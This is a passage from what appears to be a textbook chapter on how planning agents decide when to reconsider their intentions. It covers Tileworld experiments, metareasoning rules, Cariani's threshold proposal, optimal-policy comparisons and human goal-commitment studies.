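The textbook describes two common tasks of this kind. An achievement task, such as delivering a message, has a set of good states, and the agent succeeds if it brings about at least one of them. A maintenance task, such as never letting the battery run flat, has a set of bad states, and the agent succeeds if it avoids them all. In *Optimistic and Disjunctive Agent Design Problems*, Wooldridge and Dunne also consider tasks that combine the two, such as delivering the message without letting the battery run flat.

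Pass-or-fail tasks are simple to state, but designing an agent that succeeds at them can be very hard. Wooldridge proved that deciding whether any agent can succeed at a task is PSPACE-complete for both achievement and maintenance tasks, in the most general case he considered. The problem is therefore as hard as any that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, and no fast general method is known.

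The designer must also decide how often the agent has to succeed. On the strict definition, it succeeds at the task only if it succeeds on every possible run. Payne calls this a bit pessimistic, since a single unlucky run counts as failure. On the optimistic definition, one successful run is enough. An agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 1 per cent of the time both fail the strict definition and meet the optimistic one, so the designer needs the probability of success to distinguish them.

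Benchmarks for language models involve a similar choice. Many code-generation benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Two agents with the same average can score very differently on these measures, as in this invented example with five independent attempts at each task:

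| Agent | Average success | All five succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on 70% of attempts at every task | 70% | 17% | 99.8% |
| Always succeeds on 70% of tasks, never on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The first agent is better for writing programs if an automatic check can reliably identify the attempt that works. The second is better for deliveries, where a parcel left at the wrong office may be lost and the owner can learn in advance which jobs not to give the robot.

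### What the score leaves out

The Tileworld ratio depends only on how many holes the agent filled, not on how it filled them. A delivery robot scored the same way could scrape along every wall in the building without lowering its score. The designer can penalize the scrapes, because a run includes every action and the utility can depend on any of them. But she must anticipate them and decide how many deliveries each is worth. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper on the difficulty of "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall".

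Their experiment shows how much the choice of reward values can affect an agent's behaviour. They used the same small grid as Payne, with a fire as the trap and moves that slipped sideways 35 per cent of the time. They wanted two extremely cautious policies, in which an agent next to the fire chooses a move that cannot take it into the fire and relies on slips to make progress. Under a reward designed for these policies, a standard learning program soon found one of them. Under the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a policy that was close to the cautious ones but did not fully match them.

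The agent's reasoning is harder to include in a utility, because a run contains only states and actions. Two agents that always produce the same runs are "behaviourally equivalent" and have the same expected utility, even if one deliberates before every step and the other looks up its moves in a table. A high score therefore can't show that an agent reconsidered its goals at the right moments, or at all. To find out, the experimenter has to record when the agent reconsidered and what it decided, or change its rule for reconsidering and see whether the score changes.

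For the same reason, time spent reasoning affects the utility only if it changes the run. In the earlier example based on the 1991 game, the cautious agent misses its hole because the world keeps changing while it plans. If the world stopped during planning, the agent would arrive at tick 10 and score 1 instead of 0. The program and the utility are the same in both cases, but thinking too often lowers the score only when the world changes during planning.

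A running clock still penalizes only the use of time. If an agent doubles its computing power to think twice as fast, its score may rise while its owner's electricity bill rises by more than the extra holes it fills are worth. To count that cost, the owner would have to subtract it from the utility, which means deciding how much money a hole is worth.

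## Agents that decide for themselves when to reconsider

In every Tileworld experiment up to 1994, the experimenter fixed the agent's degree of commitment before the game began, so the agent could not adapt if its world began to change faster or slower. From the late 1990s, Michael Wooldridge, Simon Parsons and Martijn Schut worked on agents that would set their own degree of commitment while running.

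### The standard of optimal deliberation

An agent that decides for itself when to reconsider needs a test of when to deliberate. In *Intention Reconsideration Reconsidered*, Wooldridge and Parsons (1999) called an agent optimal if it deliberates exactly when doing so would change its intentions. Payne applies the same test to the `reconsider` function.

The model behind it has two main parts, which Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, in *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, describe formally. A control function takes the agent's beliefs and intentions and returns either "deliberate" or "act". A deliberation function takes the same beliefs and intentions and returns a set of intentions, which may be the old set. An optimal control function returns "deliberate" exactly when

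```
deliberation(beliefs, intentions) ≠ intentions
```

The agent has to run the deliberation function to find out whether this is true, which uses up the time it was trying to save. So the agent can't use the standard to make its decisions, though an experimenter can use it to mark them afterwards.

In *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999) gave a simulated robot called Milou the job of fetching potato crisps from rooms A and B and taking them to a laboratory. Its navigation system continually rated how well the current route suited the current goal, from 0 to 1, and a sharp drop in this rating prompted the robot to deliberate. About 20 seconds into the run, Milou found the main door to room A closed. The only other way in was a cluttered corridor rated 0.2, so the robot deliberated and went to room B first. When it came back, the door was still closed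 and the rating dropped again. Milou deliberated a second time, found no alternative, and took the corridor.

By the 1999 standard, Milou was right to deliberate the first time and wrong the second. But the same signal prompted Milou to deliberate both times, and the two cases differed in what deliberation would find. A practical rule therefore has to use the probability that deliberation will change something. It should also count the time deliberation takes, which the standard leaves out.

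### Treating a computation as an action

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had already developed a theory of metareasoning with both features, which Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, explain in detail. At any moment the agent has a default action, the one it will take if it stops thinking now. A computation changes nothing in the outside world, so it helps only by leading the agent to replace the default with something better. The agent can therefore value a computation as it would value any other action, by its expected results:

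```
net value of a computation =
      expected value of the action chosen after the computation
    − expected value of the default action
    − cost of the time the computation takes
```

The agent runs the computation with the highest net value and then recalculates the values. Once no computation has a positive net value, it takes the default action.

Suppose the delivery robot expects 4 points from its current trip. A new request would bring 10 points with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, and the robot can find out which by comparing the two requests. Without comparing them, it should continue its trip, because the new request is worth only 3 points on average. If it compares them, it will earn 10 points with probability 0.3 and 4 points otherwise, an average of 5.8. Before counting any delay, the comparison therefore gains the robot 1.8 points on average. If each second of delay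 loses it half a point, a three-second comparison has a net value of 0.3 points, so the robot should make it. A four-second comparison has a net value of −0.2 points, so the robot should continue its trip without comparing.

The benefit is the chance of switching (0.3) times the gain from a switch (6 points). This is the p × g of the earlier calculation for the 1990 filter, and c is the loss from the delay. Here, though, the robot itself makes the calculation for each decision. It can do so before it knows the result of the comparison, because it only needs to know how often such comparisons have led to a switch and how much it gained, which it can get from its own records.

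The calculation becomes much harder when one computation leads to another. In an example that Schut and Wooldridge adapt from Russell and Wefald, a chief executive is thinking of closing some factories and first runs a coarse simulation. If the results are unclear, she may run a more detailed one. To calculate the exact value of running the coarse simulation, she would have to consider every series of simulations that might follow it.

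Russell and Wefald avoided this with two simplifying assumptions. The agent looks only one step ahead, choosing the single computation with the greatest immediate benefit. It also values each computation as if it were the last before it acts.

The second assumption, the single-step assumption, can stop an agent from thinking when it should. Suppose a request is worth 12 points if the building is open and somebody is there to sign, and nothing otherwise. Each condition has an independent 30 per cent chance of holding, and the robot's current trip is worth 4 points. If the robot learns only that one condition holds, the request is worth 3.6 points on average, so it still won't switch. Neither check can change its decision alone, so the robot gives each a benefit of zero and makes neither. Together, though, the checks offer a 9 per cent chance of gaining 8 points, which is worth 0.72 points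 on average. If each check reduces the score by 0.2 points, the robot should make both.

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the assumption is untenable in general. They still used it in an Othello program that chose each step of its search by estimated value. The program soundly beat standard alpha-beta search with the same evaluation function, while examining significantly fewer positions. Approximating the value of thinking can therefore be worth the computation it takes, at least in a game where the program makes many similar computations and can estimate their value quickly.

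Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean had the agent decide how long to think instead of whether to think. Their approach uses "anytime" algorithms, which can stop at any point and give better answers the longer they run. If the agent knows when it must respond to each coming event, and how fast each answer improves, a scheduling procedure can divide its thinking time among the events. An agent could then make a quick, rough plan for a hole that was about to vanish, which Kinny and Georgeff's agents could not do. But the basic procedure requires a list of coming events and their times, and a Tileworld agent doesn't know when the next hole will appear.

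### The rule in the Tileworld

In 2001, Schut and Wooldridge applied Russell and Wefald's theory to the `reconsider` step of the belief-desire-intention loop. They simplified the theory by giving the agent only one possible computation, deliberation. The default action is the next move in the agent's current plan.

Like the 1991 Tileworld, theirs has no tiles, but the agent can also move diagonally. When it deliberates, it picks the nearest hole, and its planner then finds the fastest route. With the names of the variables kept, the rule is:

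```
reconsider(beliefs, intentions):
    distIH   := distance to the intended hole
    avedist  := average distance from the agent to every cell on the grid
    newholes := estimated number of holes that have appeared
                since the last deliberation
    default  := next move in the current plan
    value of default      := n(distIH)
    value of deliberating := n(avedist / newholes)
    if value of deliberating − value of default > 0:
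        return "yes"
    return "no"
```

The first three lines collect what the agent needs to know. The agent knows the distance to its target and can easily calculate the average distance to all the cells. It can't know `newholes` without looking for the holes, which is part of deliberating, so it estimates the number from the rate at which holes appear. The designer gives the agent that rate, but not when or where any hole will appear.

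The next lines turn distances into values. The function n gives shorter distances higher values, so a move towards a hole 3 steps away is worth more than a move towards one 8 steps away. The value of deliberating depends on `avedist / newholes`, a rough guess at how far away the agent's target would be if it chose again. The more holes have appeared, the closer the nearest of them is likely to be. Because n only reverses the order of distances, the final test amounts to checking whether the agent's current target is further away than this guess. If it is, the agent deliberates. Otherwise, it makes its next move.

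In the experiments, a new hole appeared every 150 world steps on average. At a dynamism of 50, the world takes 50 steps for each step the agent takes, so the agent should expect a new hole every 3 of its own steps. Suppose its target is 10 steps away, the average distance to a cell stays at 7.5, and planning takes no time.

| Steps taken | distIH | newholes | avedist / newholes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
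| 1 | 9 | 0.33 | 22.5 | Keep moving |
| 2 | 8 | 0.67 | 11.3 | Keep moving |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 7.5 | Keep moving |
| 4 | 6 | 1.33 | 5.6 | Deliberate |

If the agent finds that its target is still the nearest hole, it resets its count of new holes to zero and walks the remaining six steps without pausing again. At a dynamism of 10, it expects a new hole only every 15 steps. After five steps the guess is still 22.5, and the agent walks the whole way without deliberating, as a bold agent would. The same rule therefore makes the agent more committed when the world changes more slowly.

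The rule's estimate of the distance to the nearest new hole is crude. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, cells are on average 6.7 steps from an agent in the middle. If four holes have appeared at random, the rule puts the nearest at 6.7/4, or 1.7 steps away, when the true average is about 4, so the agent stops to deliberate more readily than it should. The rule also has no separate estimate of the chance that the target has vanished, although Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent to deliberate in that case too. It uses the number of new holes for this too, which works only because higher dynamism makes holes both appear and vanish faster.

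The most important thing the Tileworld rule omits is planning time. Russell and Wefald subtract a penalty for time, as does the general version of Schut and Wooldridge's theory. Under the Tileworld rule, longer planning even makes the agent more likely to deliberate, because more holes appear while it plans. With a planning time of 4 in the example, and the count starting when planning starts, the agent expects 1.67 new holes by the end of its first step. The guess falls to 4.5 while the target is still 9 steps away, so the agent deliberates immediately. A designer could correct this by adding the planning time to the guess, since both sides of the comparison are in steps. The agent would then compare 9 with 8.5, and would reconsider only for a hole likely to be near enough to make up for the delay.

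### The adaptive agent against fixed policies

Schut and Wooldridge compared an adaptive agent, which used this rule, with a bold agent and a cautious one.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Grid | 20 by 20 cells |
| Score of each hole | 10 points |
| Lifetime of a hole | 240 to 960 steps of the world |
| Time between new holes | 60 to 240 steps of the world |
| Dynamism | 1 to 80 |
| Planning time | 0, 1, 2 or 4 |
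| Length of a trial | 15,000 time steps |
| Trials | 25 |

At a dynamism of 10, a hole lasted 24 to 96 of the agent's moves, and at 80 it lasted only 3 to 12. All the holes had the same score, so distance was the only reason to prefer one to another.

Besides effectiveness, Schut and Wooldridge measured how many moves each agent made in a trial, which they called the cost of acting, and its commitment, which is how much of each plan it carried out before replanning. If a plan has n moves and the agent makes k of them before replanning, its commitment is (k − 1)/(n − 1). An agent that replans after 4 moves of a 10-move plan has a commitment of 3/9, or about 0.33. The cautious agent's commitment is always 0, and the bold agent's is always 1.

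When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was more effective than the bold and cautious agents at every speed. As planning time rose, its lead over the bold agent shrank, and at a planning time of 4 the two were about equally effective. Slow planning hurt the cautious agent most, as it had in 1991. Schut and Wooldridge reported the differences as curves but did not test them for statistical significance, so the small gaps between the adaptive and bold agents may be due to chance.

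They nevertheless concluded that the adaptive agent still outperformed the bold one, because it scored about the same with far fewer moves. Making fewer moves helps a robot that runs on a battery. But moves are free in the game, so by the measure used in the earlier Tileworld experiments, the two agents tie when planning is slow.

When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that. Schut and Wooldridge found this natural because sticking with a plan seems better in a world that seldom changes. But sticking with a plan normally helps by saving planning time, and here there was none to save, so this doesn't explain the bold agent's lead. Either deliberation delayed the cautious agent in some way that the planning setting didn't capture, or the cautious agent's decisions hurt its performance.

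Its decisions could have done so because it always chose the nearest hole, regardless of how long each would last. Suppose the agent is 4 steps from its target, which will vanish in 7 ticks, when a new hole that will last 30 ticks appears 3 steps away in the opposite direction. A cautious agent turns back and fills the new hole at tick 3, but it can't reach the old one until tick 10, after it has vanished. A bold agent fills the old hole at tick 4 and the new one at tick 11. An agent's current target has usually been there longer than a new hole, so keeping to it can compensate for deliberation that ignores deadlines.

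The adaptive agent's commitment fell as the world sped up, as its designers intended, but it also fell as planning time rose. The designers argued that an agent that plans slowly should replan sooner, since more will have changed in the meantime. The 1991 results suggest the opposite, because a slow planner also spends more time on each new plan. The adaptive agent's rule leaves out this time. That omission would make commitment fall as planning time rises, and may be why the agent lost its lead.

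The agent that decided for itself when to reconsider may have lost by less because its control loop did not make it plan the same route again when it deliberated and kept its target, while the cautious agent planned before every move. Part of the difference between them may therefore come from the loop rather than the rule for reconsidering. A cautious agent that checked its target before every move but planned only when the target changed would have been a useful third rival. The comparison also left out Kinny and Georgeff's target-watching agent, which did best in their 1991 experiments.

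The experiment also left part of the original problem unsolved. The adaptive agent adjusted to its position and to the time since it last deliberated, but its designers told it the world's rate of change and assumed that rate would stay constant. If a delivery robot used this rule and its office doubled its staff, the robot would keep using the old rate and reconsider too seldom. Schut and Wooldridge acknowledged that the assumption was strong and planned to let the agent learn the rates by reinforcement learning.

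### Limited perception and unreliable actions

A year earlier, in 2000, Schut and Wooldridge had compared bold and cautious agents in a wider range of worlds. They varied dynamism, planning time, how much of the grid the agent could see and how predictable the results of its actions were. A fully visible grid and predictable results were two of the simplifications that Hanks had criticised and that Pollack's 1994 experiment had kept. When planning took no time, the bold agent again did better than the cautious one, though the difference was negligible in worlds that changed very quickly.

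Limited sight and unreliable moves both give an agent new reasons to reconsider. If an agent can see five cells in every direction, it sees 121 of the 400 cells from the middle of the 20-by-20 grid. Each move brings new cells into view, so the agent may find a better hole by deliberating again even if nothing on the grid has changed. If one move in ten goes astray, a plan of ten moves works as intended only 35 per cent of the time, and an agent that never checks its position will often finish beside the hole instead of in it. How often it should check still depends on how long replanning takes.

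In the 2001 tests, the adaptive agent again had full sight and reliable actions, so its success doesn't show that the rule would work without them. An agent that can see only a short distance may miss most of the holes counted in `newholes`, and would deliberate too often trying to find them.

Schut's 2002 doctoral thesis at the University of Liverpool, *Intention reconsideration*, was on this subject. In 2004 Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons published an article that Cariani regards as the most comprehensive treatment of the Tileworld from a metareasoning perspective. It presents one model that uses the distance rule of 2001 and another that treats reconsideration as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent can't observe the state directly and keeps a probability for each state it might be in.

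This kind of model suits an agent that can't see its target. As a robot walks towards a distant office, the probability that the request still stands falls with every step. Suppose telephoning to check takes 1 tick and arriving for a cancelled request wastes 5. If the call can save all 5, it is worthwhile once the probability of cancellation exceeds one in five. The calculation can include both the imperfect information and the time needed to improve it, whereas the 2001 rule uses only an estimated number of holes. But the designer must supply the probabilities, and the calculation can become very large.

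### Cariani's objections

In 2024 Cariani argued that reconsideration needs a different kind of rule. He thinks the 1990 filter was right to judge each new option, but that comparing scores tied it too closely to one game. Suppose an agent wants to reach 100 points as soon as possible. It has 95 points and is walking to a distant hole worth 20 when a hole worth 5 opens beside it. The new hole would complete its task at once, but a filter that compares scores would reject it.

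One remedy is to compare how desirable the two options are overall and to reconsider when the new one is better by some margin. Cariani's minor objection is that a difference in desirability, like a difference in temperature, has no numerical value until one chooses a scale. A designer can solve this by setting the margin for a particular scale. His major objection is that working out how desirable an option is overall is most of the work of deliberation, so a filter that did this for every option would save hardly any work.

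The metareasoning approach avoids that work by using estimates. Cariani doubts that the distance rule's estimates are good. The agent's position and the number of new holes matter, but so do the holes' values and how near the new ones are. The features that matter may also change during a game, such as when an agent is close to a target score.

Cariani's main objection is that the rule has little to do with reasoning about reasoning. The agent compares two numbers describing its surroundings, much as a thermostat does, and calling one of them the estimated value of deliberation doesn't help explain how the agent works. The distance rule is metareasoning in the broad sense that includes any process that starts or stops deliberation, but that sense also includes every other method of reconsidering, even a fixed schedule. He also points to Bratman's view that people usually keep or reopen their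 intentions out of habit. If habit is a good way to do this, an agent can decide when to deliberate through a process that doesn't resemble deliberation.

Cariani proposes instead that the agent look at the separate features that make an option desirable, which he calls determinants. In the Tileworld these include a hole's score and its distance. Some are "known", which means that the agent has them, or a reliable estimate of them, at little or no cost. The agent reconsiders if a new option is much better than its current one in at least one known determinant:

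```
d(new option) − d(current option) > threshold for d
```

Each determinant has its own threshold. The agent compares a new option only with an intention that answers the same question, such as which hole to fill next, so a new hole can't make it rethink where to refuel. If the agent has no intention on that question yet, it considers the option later, during ordinary deliberation.

The agent does not have to use these features when it deliberates. It could value options in a complicated way and also have a rough model of its own preferences that it uses only to decide when to reconsider. Cariani took this idea from programs that generate simple explanations of what an opaque machine-learning system has done.

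The rule corrects a mistake the 1990 filter made. In the earlier example, the agent was filling hole A, which was worth 60 points and needed 14 steps of work. The table adds a fourth hole, D, and uses thresholds of 20 points and 5 steps.

| New hole | Points more than A | Steps fewer than A | Score filter of 1990 | Cariani's rule | Points per step (A: 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: 90 points, 30 steps | 30 | −16 | Considers | Considers | 3 |
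| C: 70 points, 4 steps | 10 | 10 | Ignores | Considers | 17.5 |
| D: 75 points, 10 steps | 15 | 4 | Ignores | Ignores | 7.5 |

With Cariani's rule, the agent notices C because it is quick to fill. It still wastes time on B, and it misses D, which is only somewhat better than A in both respects. Lower thresholds would lead the agent to consider D, but also more options like B. Adding determinants has a similar effect. If a poor option has a 10 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least one.

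Any quick test will make some mistakes like these, so they don't refute the rule. But whether the rule is worth using depends on how often they happen, which Cariani has not measured. He calls for simulations that compare his proposal with the alternatives, in the Tileworld and elsewhere.

### Where the thresholds come from

A defender of metareasoning can accept much of this criticism. Cariani says that his complaints about distance and the number of holes apply only to one implementation. Even if a running agent only compares two numbers, Russell and Wefald's theory is still useful for choosing which numbers to compare and where to set the threshold.

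Designers need that help with Cariani's rule, because the rule includes a threshold for every determinant but no method for setting the thresholds. Suppose that, for a while, a designer lets her agent deliberate about every new hole and records the results.

| Points more than the current hole | Chance of a switch | Average gain from a switch | Benefit of deliberating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
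| 20 to 40 | 20% | 15 | 3 |
| Over 40 | 40% | 25 | 10 |

The threshold should be 20 if the agent loses 2 points to the time spent deliberating, and 40 if it loses 5. The designer has used the formula for the net value of a computation to set the threshold, so the agent needs only a subtraction and a comparison to apply it. Russell and Wefald themselves stressed the importance of compiling reasoning into other forms, according to Furcy's (1999) summary of a chapter of their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*.

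This also answers the appeal to habit. Bratman judges such habits by their consequences, and the table lets us do the same. A habit of ignoring small improvements is reasonable for the agent that loses 5 points by deliberating, and less so for the one that loses 2.

Cariani could accept the calculation but reply that the designer does it, so the agent still doesn't reason about its own reasoning. In a stable world, that would leave little difference between the two sides. In a changing world, the figures in the table go out of date. When the office doubles its staff, both the chance of a switch and the loss from a delay will change, and a threshold of 20 may become as unsuitable as a fixed degree of commitment. Cariani mentions that thresholds might vary with time or circumstances but doesn't develop the idea. An agent that kept its own records could update the table and reset its thresholds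 every few hundred holes. Its filter would still use as little computation as Cariani wants, and the agent would need to work out what its thinking had been worth only during these occasional revisions.

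## Commitment compared with optimal policies and with human behaviour

An agent with an optimal policy has no intentions to rethink. The disagreement between Cariani and the defenders of metareasoning, about how an agent should decide when to rethink its intentions, therefore doesn't apply to it. Its designer has worked out the best action for every possible state of the grid, so at each step the agent observes the state and looks up its move. When a new hole appears, the state changes and the agent looks up a different entry, which lets it change direction at any step without stopping to think.

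### Why the optimal policy is usually out of reach

The difficulty is the number of states. Simari and Parsons counted them for the Tileworld without tiles, describing each state by the agent's position and by whether each cell holds a hole. On a grid n cells wide and n cells high, the agent has n² possible positions, and each of the n² cells either holds a hole or doesn't:

```
number of states = n² × 2^(n²)
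```

| Grid | States |
|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 4,608 |
| 4 by 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 by 5 | 838,860,800 |
| 6 by 6 | about 2.5 trillion |
| 7 by 7 | about 3 × 10^16 |
| 20 by 20 | about 10^123 |

The standard way to calculate the policy is value iteration, a form of dynamic programming that repeatedly updates the value of every state until the values converge. In 2004 Simari and Parsons put the practical limit at a 4 by 4 grid, or perhaps 5 by 5. Faster computers raise this limit slowly, because going from 5 by 5 to 6 by 6 multiplies the number of states by nearly 3,000.

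The formula overstates the problem, since most of the states it counts contain far more holes than ever appear together. But it also leaves out each hole's age, which an optimal policy would have to consider. Holes in Schut and Wooldridge's experiments had limited lifetimes, so an old hole was more likely than a new one to vanish soon, and including age would add many more states.

### Approximate policies against intentions

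Simari and Parsons wanted to measure how far a belief-desire-intention agent falls short of the optimum. They could not calculate the optimum for a grid of any interesting size, so they compared several approximate policies with an adaptive agent that Schut had programmed.

In some of these policies, the agent considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. With three, a 7 by 7 grid has about 963,000 states, slightly fewer than a 4 by 4 grid in which all the holes are considered. But the agent loses useful information. If it considers only the nearest hole, it can't choose sensibly between two equally near holes when one of them is beside a cluster of others. Simari and Parsons tried to correct this by giving the agent a measure of how crowded the area around each hole was, but this seemed to lower its score.

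Another policy treated the grid as if it were smaller. It covered a 7 by 7 window centred on the agent with four solved 4 by 4 grids, which overlapped by one row or column. The solution to each small grid gave a recommended move, and the agent took the one with the highest expected value.

Simari and Parsons ran each agent 20 times at each speed. On a 7 by 7 grid, the three-hole policy generally did best among the approximations. It also beat the belief-desire-intention agent, even when that agent's planning took no time. The result was reversed on a 20 by 20 grid, where the belief-desire-intention agent, with a planning time of 2, was far ahead in slow worlds and never behind, though the scores converged in the fastest worlds. Simari and Parsons published these results as curves, without numbers for the gaps, and called the work preliminary.

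An optimal policy would do at least as well as any approximation, so the belief-desire-intention agent must fall short of the optimum on the small grid by at least as much as it fell short of the approximation. Commitment may not have caused the loss, because the agent plans a route to one hole at a time, whereas a policy also takes account of how well each move places the agent for later holes. Even an agent that reconsidered at every step without losing any time could lose points by ignoring the holes after the next one.

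On the large grid, the agent with the moving window could see only three cells in each direction, or at most 49 of the 400 cells, while the other agent could see all of them. A rough method that used the whole grid therefore beat a more exact one that used about an eighth of it. Better approximations might have improved performance, and Simari and Parsons planned to try some.

The comparison also leaves out the time spent calculating the policy, because the designer calculates it before the game starts. The belief-desire-intention agent plans during the game and loses time whenever it does. This favours the policy as long as the world behaves as the designer assumed. If holes start to appear twice as often, the probabilities behind the policy are wrong, and someone has to recalculate it.

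### A shortcut, or something more

Simari and Parsons treat the belief-desire-intention agent as an approximation to an optimal policy. On this view, commitment saves computation, and a designer with a powerful enough computer could do without it.

*A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (Rens and Moodley, 2018) combines the two approaches. While running, its agent calculates a good course of action a limited number of steps ahead. The agent's desire for each goal grows while the goal remains unsatisfied. Because these desires keep shifting, the agent gives its current intentions precedence over other goals to avoid vacillating. It drops an intention that is taking unusually long to satisfy.

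Others think commitment does more than save computation. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025), in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, review the evidence on people and propose that commitment saves mental effort, protects decisions from passing temptations, and helps with motivation. As an example of temptation, somebody who decides in the morning to cook lasagne may prefer a takeaway when she walks past the shop in the evening, and commitment helps her keep to the better choice. As an example of motivation, people may play football for exercise and friendship, but during the game it is easier to act on the aim of winning. Bratman adds that commitment makes people more predictable, which helps others and their own later selves to plan.

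Temptation and motivation are irrelevant to a Tileworld agent, whose preferences never change and which earns points as soon as it reaches a hole. Predictability doesn't matter either, since the agent is alone on the grid. Predictability could matter for an office robot, because people who know where the robot is going can keep out of its way. A designer might therefore want such a robot to be committed even if it could calculate an optimal policy for its deliveries.

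A more sceptical explanation of human persistence is the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because of what they have already invested in it. Holton and colleagues reply that people become committed before they have invested anything. In one experiment they describe, adults and children chose between two goals and learned only afterwards what each would require. Participants tended to keep their first choice even though they had not yet begun to pursue it.

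### People and a planner on the same grid

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, tested whether people commit themselves even when doing so lowers their performance. They gave people and an optimal planner the same task, which was to move a hungry character on a 15 by 15 grid to either of two equally good restaurants in as few steps as possible. The instructions did not mention commitment. The planner was a Markov decision process with random error added to imitate human slips.

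In the first experiment, 50 students each made ten trips. The two restaurants were equally far from the start, usually about ten steps away. At each step there was a 10 per cent chance that a random drift would push the character into a neighbouring cell. On the last trip, the experimenters secretly controlled the drift. As soon as the player moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the drift pushed the character the opposite way, which left the chosen restaurant two steps further away than the other.

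Of the 50 people, 35 still went to their original restaurant, whereas the planner never did in 50 simulations. People were also more likely to persist if they had taken longer to reveal their choice, which fits the idea that an intention takes time to form.

A simpler explanation is that people just kept pressing the same key, but the second experiment is harder to explain this way. Twenty people came to crossroads with two equally short paths, one leading efficiently to only one restaurant and the other to both. The planner's policy favoured neither path. People who reached the crossroads after four steps took the path to a single restaurant 86 per cent of the time. Cheng and colleagues call this "self-binding", after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast.

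The experimenters repeated the test online with 61 people. The preference was weaker, at 64 per cent, and it disappeared when they moved the restaurants slightly so that both paths kept both options open. The shape of the crossroads therefore didn't cause the preference. When the crossroads came at the very start, people chose the path to a single restaurant only 34 per cent of the time, apparently because they preferred to keep their options open until they had decided.

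In the last experiment, 20 people collected dots on a grid that always held two. Whenever a player took one, a new dot appeared elsewhere. If the old and new dots were equally near, people slightly favoured the old one, as if they had already planned to go there next. They also started moving towards it sooner, after 353 milliseconds compared with 405 for a new dot.

| Sign of commitment | Test | People | Planner |
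|---|---|---|---|
| Persisting with a goal | A drift makes the other restaurant nearer | 70% keep their goal | 0% |
| Self-binding | One of two equally short paths rules out a restaurant | 86% take it after four steps | No preference |
| Committing to the next goal early | An old and a new dot are equally near | About 57% choose the old one | No preference |

These results show that people don't behave like this particular planner. But a planner would also have persisted after the drift if its state had recorded which restaurant it last headed for and its reward had included a large enough penalty for switching. The tests can therefore detect commitment in an agent's behaviour, but not whether the agent has a separate store of intentions like the one in the 1988 architecture.

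### Commitment in company

People might persist simply to avoid the effort of planning again. Cheng and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because many of their maps had no barriers and a new route took almost no thought. Players also had to think to see which path at the crossroads kept both restaurants within reach.

In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) repeated the restaurant task in four settings, with 50 people in each. Participants played alone, alone with somebody reading a book in the room, or on a shared grid with either a real person or a program they believed was a person. The table shows how many people kept their goal after the engineered drift, and how many more steps they took than necessary.

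| Setting | Kept their goal | Extra steps, engineered drift | Extra steps, ordinary trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 56% | 1.24 | 0.51 |
| Beside a program | 88% | 1.88 | 1.67 |
| Beside a person | 92% | 2.48 | 1.00 |
| Someone reading in the room | 86% | 1.88 | 0.53 |

The effort of planning a new route was the same in every setting, so it can't by itself explain why people persisted more in company. Players did no worse on ordinary trips when the reader was present, which is evidence against the idea that the reader distracted them and made them slower to rethink. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people see keeping to a goal as a virtue and do it more when others might notice. People who shared the grid also tended to avoid the other player's restaurant, although the instructions said this was unnecessary, so they were evidently using the other player's movements to predict where that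 player was going.

Each person faced the engineered drift only once, so the percentages are imprecise. The 56 per cent for people playing alone is lower than the 70 per cent found in 2023, but the difference is seven people and could easily be due to chance. The increase when people played in company is larger and appeared in all three settings.

This makes human behaviour a doubtful model for a delivery robot. If people persist partly for social reasons, a robot that copied them would sometimes take longer routes to protect a reputation it doesn't need. People also seem to develop this kind of commitment during childhood. In *The development of commitment*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues studied 50 children aged five and six. Cheng and colleagues report that the six-year-olds committed themselves to a future goal but the five-year-olds did not.

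### Scores that hide commitment

On the first nine trips of the 2023 experiment, when all drifts were random, people reached their original restaurant 96 per cent of the time and the planner 92 per cent. The planner usually kept its goal because each step towards a restaurant made that restaurant the nearer one, so it looked committed until something made the other restaurant nearer. Someone who saw only those trips might therefore have missed the difference between the planner and people.

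The difference would hardly have shown in the score either. A person who persisted after the engineered drift took two extra steps, which is about 2 per cent of the total for ten trips of ten steps. At the crossroads, both paths were equally short, so the preference had no effect on the score.

To detect commitment, an experimenter therefore has to create situations where committed and uncommitted agents would act differently. In the Tileworld, she could open a new hole two steps nearer than the target just after the agent had set off. If planning took no time, an agent that only wanted the nearest hole would switch. With a planning time of 4, switching would take longer than continuing, as in the earlier example from the 1991 game, so persistence would not be evidence of commitment unless the new hole were more than four steps nearer.

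Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, measured commitment in people with a game in which every choice could reveal it. The player fills a net with one kind of sea animal and can switch to another kind at any time, but switching empties the net. Suppose the net holds 12 of the 33 crabs needed to fill it. If each round offers 3 crabs or 7 fish, filling the net takes seven more rounds with crabs but only five with fish. People often stayed with their first choice too long. According to the 2025 review by Holton and colleagues, they responded more to a fall in the value of their current goal than to an equal rise in the value of another. The best agent in Kinny and Georgeff's experiments followed a similar rule, replanning when its target vanished but ignoring new holes.

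In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave a text version of the game to five language models, 40 times each. They calculated persistence bias, which is how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. It is 0 for an optimal player and negative for one that switches too readily.

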